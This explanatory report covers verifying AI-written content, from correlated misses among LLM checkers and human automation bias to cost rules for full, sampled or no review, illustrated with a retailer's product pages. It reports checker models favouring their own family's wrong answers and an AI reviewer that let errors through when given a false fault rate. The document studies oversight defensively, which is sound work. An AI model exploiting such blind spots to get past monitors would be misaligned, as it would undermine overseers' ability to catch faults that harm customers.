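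Asking a different question helps only if the answer depends on different evidence. Rewording the same question does little. When Hossain and colleagues tested two prompt styles, judges with different styles shared as many errors on the main dataset as judges with the same style. Starting a fresh session with the same model also makes little difference. In Song's test, a fresh session and a review in the original conversation shared about 60 percent of their findings, while two fresh sessions shared 52 percent.

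A better pair of questions would be "Does the data sheet support each claim in this description?" and "Does this description contain each warning in the data sheet?" The first can catch an invented claim but not a missing almond warning, while the second can do the reverse. Fox and colleagues found that judges detect omissions better when they first list the source's facts, which supports splitting the questions this way. They did not measure how often checkers miss the same error, though, so the retailer would have to test how much the second question adds.

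A checker is less likely to share the writer's mistakes if it comes from a different developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking by a different model family improved results more than checking by the same model or family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, checkers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session with the writer's identity hidden.

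Using different developers does much less to stop two strong checkers from failing together. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. If checkers missed faults at these models' error rates, about 8 percent for the leading models and 34 percent for the small ones, two leading models with an error correlation of 0.56 would jointly miss 4.8 percent of faults. A leading model paired with a small one would miss 3.6 percent. But if the small model also flagged 34 percent of sound items, reviewers would receive over 300 extra descriptions per 1,000 checked, so adding it makes sense only where a joint miss would have very serious consequences.

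A better writing model can also make errors harder for the checkers to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, three checkers all caught errors by the weakest of the three writing models more easily than errors by the stronger ones. This is another reason to measure the checkers again after upgrading the writing model, even if the fault rate falls.

### Measuring joint misses on a test set

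The company can use the faulty items in its test set to measure how often several checkers miss the same item. It runs every checker on every faulty item, with the same sources and settings as the live pipeline, and records which checkers missed each one. Separate miss rates are not enough, because they do not show whether the checkers miss the same items.

In Song's experiment, two reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One was a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the material, and the other was GPT-5.4.

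| | GPT-5.4 missed | GPT-5.4 caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude missed | 65 | 29 | 94 |
| Claude caught | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Total | 86 | 64 | 150 |

The joint miss rate is 65 of 150, or 43 percent. Independent checkers with these totals would have missed about 54 errors together, or 36 percent. The correlation comes directly from the counts:

r = (both missed × both caught − only first missed × only second missed) / √(product of the four row and column totals)

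The correlation between the two models' misses (the phi coefficient) is (65 × 35 − 29 × 21) / √(94 × 56 × 86 × 64), or about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 57 percent of all the errors but 69 percent of those that Claude had missed. The company should use the second rate to decide whether another checker is worth its cost, because it applies to the errors that the first checker misses.

The mixed pair still did better than two fresh Claude sessions, which jointly missed 57 percent. But it was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair's joint miss rate also ranged from 43 to 55 percent depending on which runs were paired, and the table shows the best case. A company should run each LLM judge several times and average the joint miss rate over all the pairings.

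Each kind of fault needs its own table, because a single overall r can hide a kind that every checker misses. If all the checkers miss every fault of one kind, r is undefined for that kind and the joint miss rate is 100 percent.

The company should also plant faults at different points in the pipeline. If it plants them only in finished drafts, the source records stay correct, and it won't discover when both checkers trust the same wrong record. The retailer can change the fibre content in a test copy of the data sheet, delete the almond warning from a summary and add a false claim to a draft. It then runs the rest of the pipeline on each altered document and checks the results against the true record.

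Joint misses are rarer than single misses, so measuring them takes more items. If two checkers miss the same 24 of 200 faulty items, the joint miss rate is 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 17 percent. The company must count each item once, because ten judges assessing 100 items do not provide 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated such verdicts as independent, 79 percent of their comparisons on one set of questions looked statistically significant, compared with 52 percent when they counted each item once.

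Finally, the company runs the same checkers on sound items and counts the false alarms, which are the items that at least one checker flags. It compares the joint miss rate with the target it set from the harm rating, and the number of false alarms with the number of items its reviewers can read. If the retailer's target is 8 percent and each checker misses 20 percent, the pair meets the target only if r is 0.25 or lower. If r is higher, changing the second checker's record or question is likely to help more than adding a third judge of the same kind.

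## Measuring the human reviewers

Human reviewers also miss errors, and published tests suggest that their miss rate is often high. One journal planted nine major errors in papers reporting clinical trials, and its peer reviewers found 2.6 on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, so they missed about 71 percent. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none. In a test that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

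Peer reviewers also have to judge whether a study is worth publishing, so someone who only compares a jacket description with its data sheet should do better. The company won't know how much better until it tests its own reviewers.

### Why people miss faults

People overlook faults more often when faults are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the proportion of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

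In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the normal workload than in the later session. The cases were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

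Comparing a sentence with a data sheet is a different task from searching an image, so the retailer shouldn't use these miss rates. But if the effect also applies to text, a good automated checker makes the job harder for the person who reviews after it. In the retailer's example, only 1.16 percent of the descriptions that the checker passes are faulty, so a person who reads only those will rarely find a fault.

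People also defer to automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

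Language models have a similar effect. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. Deference to the errors may not explain the whole gap. The other group received correct advice in all six cases, which may have raised its scores, and no group worked without AI for comparison.

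In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer each question alone before they saw an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no cited source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder.

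In the 2026 study *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The rate at which they gave in to wrong advice must have been higher, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

Attention also drifts during long, uneventful work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Software developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) report that the volume and size of AI-assisted changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped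 reviews. Neither study shows how many product descriptions a person can read before attention falls. The retailer could find out by comparing how many planted faults its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

Finally, a reviewer may lack the knowledge or the sources to recognise a fault. People notice nonsense from a language model on subjects they know well but are more likely to miss it on other subjects, according to *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the facts in AI-written sentences that an AI checker was unsure about. The workers were right 69.3 percent of the time on their own and 73.3 percent when they had search results and quotations that the AI had selected.

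### When a person and an AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI checker can make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

When people did better alone than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same research team illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people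 who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. The same team's update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the loss again. Across 171 results, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data with only small human audits, so some of the data may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier one and almost all the studies were new. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison was exploratory. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two medical trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which physicians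 with AI did better than physicians without it but not clearly better than AI alone.

One arrangement that has worked is to give people only the items they judge more accurately than the AI does. In Jain and colleagues' full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of several workers 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the workers 71.3 percent. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent when the workers also saw the AI's search results and quotations.

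Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on a broader set of questions and found almost no gain. The combination scored 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. Both studies used online workers, so specialists might add more, but they can't add much unless the company knows which items to give them.

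In over 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision and could overrule a correct AI. But in a pipeline where either the checker or the person can stop an item, adding the person cannot let more faults through, though it will add false alarms. That protection is lost if the reviewer can release items that the checker flagged, so the company should count how often reviewers dismiss correct flags.

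### When output outgrows the reviewers

Even good reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that in June 2025 set out to double its output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the product, had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level.

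The share of the company's pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers wrote comments on about 21 percent of pull requests, down from about 39 percent, and still approved about 50 percent without comment. An approval without comment can follow careful reading, but the typical reviewer approved twice as many pull requests this way as before, while still commenting on about three a month.

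AI output can get less human review because of who submits it rather than because AI produced it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

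He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many defects and would be even less useful to the retailer. Faulty code may crash or fail a test, but a false fibre percentage can stay on a product page until somebody tests the fabric. But product descriptions are short and similar, so a person with the data sheet open may check them faster than they could check new code.

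The retailer can face the same imbalance between output and reviewers. If its pipeline triples its output and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have a third of the time for each item or will have to skip some. A log that records only approvals might not show this, so the retailer should also track the time spent per item and the share of items that reviewers change or reject. AI assistance may not solve the problem. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up.

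### Designing a review that works

The reviewer should see each claim beside the record that could prove it wrong. For a "nut free" claim, that record is the supplier's full allergen statement, including the sentence about the factory. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the whole task alone. A passage the AI picks to support its own claim is less useful, since a convincing citation misled the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. The reviewer should find the value in the record and enter it, and a fixed rule can then compare it with the draft.

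The reviewer should also decide before seeing any automated verdict. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, workers who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI had got wrong. With more practice, workers no longer gained from the selected evidence, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. So the company has to retest the screen as its reviewers gain experience.

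Having reviewers decide before they see the checker's result is only partial protection, because the physicians who abandoned correct answers had all recorded them beforehand. It is safer to treat the reviewer's first decision as final and send any disagreement with the checker to a second person. If reviewers receive only flagged items, they already know the checker's result, so the company should mix in some items that the checker passed.

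One trial points the other way. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Every physician could see the recommendations, so the trial doesn't show whether hiding them would have worked better. But a content reviewer has to see the AI's draft, so warnings about particular claims may be worth testing, although a wrong green light could make the reviewer less careful.

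Reviewers need enough time, and rejecting an item must be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A screen that allows approval with one click but requires a written explanation for each rejection will have the same effect. A rejection must also stop the item from being published, whereas the Washington Post's podcasts went ahead despite failing their tests.

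Finally, the company should test its reviewers by slipping seeded errors into their normal workload. The software blocks the seeded items from publication even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the company does this but not which items are seeded. Seeded items have to be rare, as in the hospital experiment, because a special test in which half the items are faulty will make reviewers look better than they are.

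Giving each of five reviewers one seeded fault a day produces 60 results in 12 working days. If the reviewers miss 18 of the faults, their miss rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 to 43 percent. Sixty results are enough to judge the review process but too few to judge any one reviewer. The company should also record the kind of fault. If all five reviewers miss deleted warnings, the problem is probably the screen or the instructions.

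Seeding, or planting known cases among the items under review, is better established as a way to measure reviewers than to improve their detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

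### One reviewer's day

Suppose the retailer's pipeline writes 400 descriptions in a day and 20 of them are faulty. One reviewer has three hours and 20 minutes, enough to read all 400 for 30 seconds each or 40 of them for five minutes each. Assume the reviewer misses 70 percent of faults at the faster speed and 20 percent at the slower one. These rates are invented, and the retailer would have to measure its own.

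| What the reviewer reads | Faulty items among them | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 400, for 30 seconds each | 20 | 6 |
| 40 chosen at random, for five minutes each | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 that the automated checker flagged, for five minutes each | 11.9 | 9.5 |

The last row uses the checker from the earlier example, which misses 20 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound items. It would flag 54 of the 400 descriptions, and 14 of these would have to wait for the next day.

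A reviewer could skim all 400 items, 20 of them faulty, or read only 40 carefully. If those 40 are chosen at random, skimming catches more faults unless it misses over 92 percent of them. Careful reading catches more if the 40 include at least eight of the faulty items. Choosing flagged items may also help the reviewer stay alert, since about 30 percent of them are faulty, compared with 5 percent of all items.

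The count gives every fault equal weight. If two of the 20 faults are false safety claims, skimming would catch 0.6 of them on average. If only 40 descriptions make safety claims, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each would catch an average of 1.6 of the two, but would leave most of the other 18 faults to the automated checks. For an outdoor retailer that also sells food, reading those 40 closely may well be the better use of the reviewer's time.

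### Whether to drop weak review

If reviewers miss most faults, a company might do better without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a theoretical case for this, using a model in which people ignore the overlap between what they know and what the AI knows, and so count the same evidence twice. In the model, a good enough AI does better alone than with a person's help, although a person who combined the two sources of information perfectly would always add something. A weak review step can also make everyone else careless, as when each party involved in the Chicago Sun-Times reading list relied on another to check it.

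The usual defence of human review is that people catch different faults from automated checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI found every error it was able to detect, AI-only review brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary human review of the cases the AI had not flagged raised the number to 27. But the simulation assumes that the AI cannot detect some types of error, so it shows that human review helps if people and AI miss different errors, but doesn't prove that they do.

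The physicians who checked patient messages caught missing information about as often as false information, whereas the LLM judges in Fox and colleagues' own tests were much worse at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because the two tests used different tasks and texts.

People can also answer for the result. A reviewer can explain a decision to an injured customer or refuse to approve a claim, and in some cases the law accepts only a person's approval. But accountability is a weak reason for human review when the reviewer has 30 seconds and no source to check against. The reviewer's name is on the record, but they had no real chance to find the fault, and the company has mainly arranged for someone to take the blame.

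The decision should depend on how many faults the reviewers catch in items that the automated checks passed. In the retailer's example with 1,000 descriptions, the checker passes 865, of which 10 are faulty. A reviewer who misses 70 percent of these faults finds three, after more than seven hours at 30 seconds per description. If all 10 faults came from a wrong data sheet and the reviewer has only that sheet, they will probably find none. The retailer can then drop that review and use the time to compare safety claims with laboratory reports. But if seeded tests show that the reviewer regularly catches missing allergy warnings that the checker doesn't, the review of food descriptions is worth keeping, even if the reviewer misses many other faults.

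## Choosing between reviewing every item, a sample or none

The company now has a harm rating for each kind of claim, an answer from counsel, and measured miss rates for its checkers and reviewers, and it must use these to make a decision about each item. It should consider them in a fixed order, because a good result on one can't always make up for a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. However an average score is weighted, it can rank a system that fails completely on one critical kind of error above one that is moderately good at everything.

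Suppose the retailer scores two checkers on ten equally weighted criteria. One is perfect on nine but never detects a missing allergy warning, so it averages 90 percent. It ranks above the other, which scores 80 percent on all ten. To keep averages from hiding such failures, Lonkar sets a separate limit for each critical kind of error and uses averages only to rank the systems that meet every limit.

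### The order of the decision

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a person? | That person reviews every item | Next question |
| Could one error do grave or lasting harm? | Next question | Use the cost rule below |
| Do tests show that few enough faults get past the checks? | Next question | A person reviews every item |
| Do those tests allow for checkers that fail together? | Next question | A person reviews every item until the company has measured the joint miss rate |
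| Could the company withdraw a faulty item before anyone acts on it? | Publish on automated checks and review a random sample | A person reviews every item |

The legal question comes first because no test result can change the answer.

If a claim has a high harm rating, a person checks that claim in every item unless the company can justify an exception. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming thought relying on inspection was hazardous and costly. But he accepted that extreme cases, such as threats to safety, may require inspecting everything, according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*.

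To justify an exception, the company first writes down the highest leftover fault rate it will accept for that kind of claim. It then runs its tests and compares the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval for the fault rate, not with the best estimate. As Lonkar points out, the company must not relax the limit after seeing the errors. A company with several limits needs more certainty about each. With ten limits, it needs a 99.5 percent bound on each to be 95 percent confident that it meets them all.

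If an item passes through several checkers, the company must calculate the leftover fault rate from their joint miss rate.

Faulty content must be withdrawn before it causes harm. The retailer can't ensure that for a "nut free" claim on a live page, so a person still needs to check the claim. A production record that nobody will use until the jackets ship next week could be released after automated checks alone, provided that a person reviews the sample this week. For less harmful content, easy withdrawal lowers the loss in the cost rule. It also means that web pages can be sampled after publication, whereas marketing emails must be sampled before they are sent because they can't easily be withdrawn.

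### When review is worth its cost

Consider an item that has passed the automated checks. Reviewing it prevents a loss only if the item is faulty and the reviewer notices. Review is therefore worth its cost when:

leftover fault rate × share of faults caught × loss per fault > cost of one review

The retailer's checker passed 865 descriptions, of which 10 (1.16 percent) were faulty. If each review costs $4 and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the faults, reviewing all 865 costs $3,460 and catches seven faults, or about $494 per fault caught. Reviewing them all therefore saves money when the average fault costs more than about $494.

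| Loss per fault | Cost of 865 reviews | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $3,460 | $350 | $150 |
| $20,000 | $3,460 | $140,000 | $60,000 |

If a fault costs $50, such as a refund for a jacket with fewer pockets than the page listed, the retailer would pay about ten times as much for review as it saved. If a fault costs $20,000, such as a distributor's return of a bulk order because the page listed the wrong fabric weight, review would save about 40 times its cost, but the reviewer would still miss three faults that cost $60,000 in total. Review can therefore be better than no review under this rule and still not be good enough. At those stakes, the retailer could easily afford another check against a different record.

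Lonkar derives the same condition but counts every fault that remains after review, including those the reviewer introduces. If the reviewer introduces a fault into one in 500 correct descriptions, the 865 reviews remove seven faults and add almost two, which raises the break-even loss to about $654.

Deming's all-or-none rule covers the simple case in which the inspector catches every defect. In *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming calls the cost of inspecting one part k1 and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part k2. If a share p of the parts is defective, inspecting a part costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average. The manufacturer should therefore inspect every part if p is above k1/k2 and none if p is below it.

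One television maker in Deming's book tested every incoming circuit at a cost of 30 cents. Only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were defective, and replacing one later cost $30. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1 percent, so it wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In other cases, checking every item is cheaper. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells Deming's example of a department store that could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Only one transaction in 1,000 was wrong, but the break-even rate was one in 2,000, so the store should have checked them all.

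Under this rule, reviewing half the items is never better than both reviewing all of them and reviewing none, because if one item is worth reviewing, so is every other item with the same fault rate and loss. The company can do better only by finding groups that differ in fault rate or loss, and Deming suggests treating each supplier separately where possible. Suppose a typical fault costs the retailer $200. The leftover fault rate is 0.2 percent for tents, whose maker supplies careful data sheets, and 4 percent for gloves, whose maker does not. A review saves an average of 28 cents on a tent description and $5.60 on a glove description, so at $4 a review the retailer should review only the gloves.

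Whether to review every item, a sample or none depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, each with nine figures. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs were faulty. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either none or all of the figures in 96 percent of reviews, switching between the two near the break-even rate.

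In another part of the test, 30 percent of the briefs were faulty but the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the times stated in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. This suggests that an agent allowed to decide how much to check can let errors through if a company gives it an outdated fault rate. Lijo tested only one model, with those times written into its prompt, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

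Even worthwhile reviews may not fit into the working week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI output, states that the number of items times the time per review cannot exceed the reviewers' available hours. At four minutes each, the retailer's 865 reviews take almost 58 hours, so a team with 40 hours can't do them all at that depth. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions cut the time examiners had for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

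When reviewers are fully booked, $4 also understates the cost of a review, because each review delays the work behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats this delay as a congestion cost and finds that it should make reviewers more selective. If the same four minutes could save $10 on another item, the retailer should use $10 instead of $4 in the rule, which raises the break-even loss to about $1,236.

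Full review can also use up most of what the company gained by automating. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that an AI tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing, as when the tool copies fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. Lijo calculates from this that even instant drafts would make the work at most 3.7 times faster. If reviewing a safety leaflet takes as long as writing one, the retailer may as well have a person write it.

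### What a sample can show

A company that decides not to review its items still has to check some of them. Deming insisted that a rule of no inspection did not mean going without information, and a company needs a current fault rate to apply the cost rule. A random sample supplies that rate, but whether it also protects customers depends on how common the fault is.

If a share p of a large batch is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

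| Share of the batch that is faulty | Sample of 20 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |

A sample of 20 items will almost certainly include a fault that affects 30 percent of a batch, such as a wrong washing temperature in the template for synthetic jackets. It has only a 2 percent chance of including a fault that affects one item in 1,000. These figures assume the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 70 percent of them, the chance of finding the common fault is still 99 percent, but the chance of finding the rare one falls to 1.4 percent.

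Finding a fault is also more useful when other items share it. Once the reviewer has seen the wrong temperature, the retailer can correct the template and search for every page that used the template. If an agent invented a claim about one pair of gloves, the reviewer can correct that page but learns little about where other invented claims might be.

Deming points out that in a stable process, the faults in a sample don't predict the faults in the rest of its batch. If each item independently has a 1.16 percent chance of being faulty, finding two faults among 20 items doesn't change the odds for the others. The sample helps to estimate the average fault rate, but it can't identify a bad batch because the batches differ only by chance.

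*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) shows how little a sample protects against rare faults. In its example, a supplier has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and sends another 1,000 every day. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6 percent chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding them all good raises this to 99.7 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, the buyer has to inspect 760 of the 1,000.

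A sample can help decide what to do with a whole batch if the fault rate varies unpredictably above and below the break-even rate. Deming recommends Joyce Orsini's rules for this case. Under them, a company inspects everything if a fault costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if a fault costs less than 10 times as much. In between, it inspects 200 items, then the rest only if it finds a fault.

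Under Orsini's rules, the retailer would review every item for the $20,000 fault, which costs 5,000 times as much as a review, and a sample of 200 for the $50 fault, which costs 12.5 times as much. But sampling a stable pipeline would waste money. At a steady leftover fault rate of 1.16 percent, the reviewer would find a fault in about 80 percent of the samples, and each time this would trigger a full review that costs more than it saves at $50 a fault.

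A company that borrows a standard sampling plan from manufacturing should check what its "acceptable quality limit" means. According to Baudin, a limit of 1 percent means that 1 percent is the highest defect rate at which the plan will still pass 95 percent of batches. Many people take it to be the highest defect rate in any batch the plan accepts, but the same plan may pass half of all batches in which 10 percent of the items are defective.

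### What a clean sample proves

If a sample of n items contains no faults, the 3/n limit on a checker's miss rate also applies to the fault rate. When the true fault rate is p, the probability of a sample with no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise consider an operation safe because it hasn't yet harmed anyone. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

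A sample of 300 items with no faults supports the claim that the fault rate is below 1 percent. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items with no faults, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of them, 300 approvals support a limit of about 1.4 percent.

The items also have to be independent. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can make the result look much more certain than it is. If the retailer checks 300 descriptions from one template, those checks count as about one independent trial.

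Seeded errors let the retailer confirm a very low limit with fewer items, because a faulty item goes out only if the pipeline writes a fault and the checks miss it. Suppose experts find no false allergy claims in 300 independent drafts, and the checker catches all 300 seeded ones in a separate test. The retailer can then be at least 90 percent confident that the fault rate and the miss rate are both below 1 percent, which together put the share of items that are faulty and get through below one in 10,000. It has examined 600 items instead of 30,000. The result depends on the checker catching natural faults as reliably as seeded ones.

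A sample with no errors can sometimes show that a full check isn't worth its cost. In Lijo's test, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, so its error rate was probably below 2.1 percent. That is less than half the 4.5 percent at which a full check became worth its cost. The AI reviewer still checked every figure in 20 of those briefs and corrected nothing. Its work helped make the process more than twice as expensive as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

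Review can look worthwhile at the upper bound on the fault rate but not at the true rate. After 300 descriptions with no faults, the upper bound is 1 percent. If a fault loses the retailer $20,000 and a reviewer catches 70 percent of faults, the cost rule at that bound gives an average saving of $140 per review, so the retailer would review everything. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, each review saves an average of 14 cents, and the reviewers' time would do more good elsewhere. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions. They recommend using all the available information, which for the retailer could include the fault rate of a similar pipeline. The retailer should use its best estimate of the fault rate in the cost rule and keep the upper bound for testing a limit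 on grave harm.

### Losses that are hard to count

The cost rule needs an estimate of the loss per fault, and often nobody can agree on one. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, wrote that no one could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the resulting loss of business. Baudin considers Deming's inspection formula logically sound, but says that damage to the company's reputation makes up most of the cost of a defect and is hard to quantify. The retailer can easily look up the refund on a leaky jacket, but not the sales it loses if the customer never comes back.

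The retailer often doesn't need an exact figure for the loss. Lijo suggests reporting the loss at which the decision changes, here $494, so that people can compare it with their own estimates. If those estimates range from $60 to $200, all of them are below $494 and the retailer can skip the review. If they range from $2,000 to $50,000, all of them are above it and the review is worthwhile. A range of $300 to $800 doesn't settle the decision, but a wrong choice then costs little. Reviewing wastes about $1.57 per item if the loss is $300, and not reviewing costs about $2.47 per item if it is $800. When the fault rate is close to break-even, Deming would inspect everything, because that is the fastest way to collect information.

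This answer works less well when a few faults are far worse than the rest. Suppose 99 faults in 100 cost $50 each and the other costs $20,000. The average fault costs $249.50, so the retailer would review nothing. If the $20,000 faults all involve one kind of claim, the retailer can calculate their cost separately. But some harms, such as a severe allergic reaction, shouldn't be weighed against a $4 review, so the question about grave harm comes before the cost rule. Deming, who also saw limits to this kind of calculation, guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or would still have been studying it in 1975.

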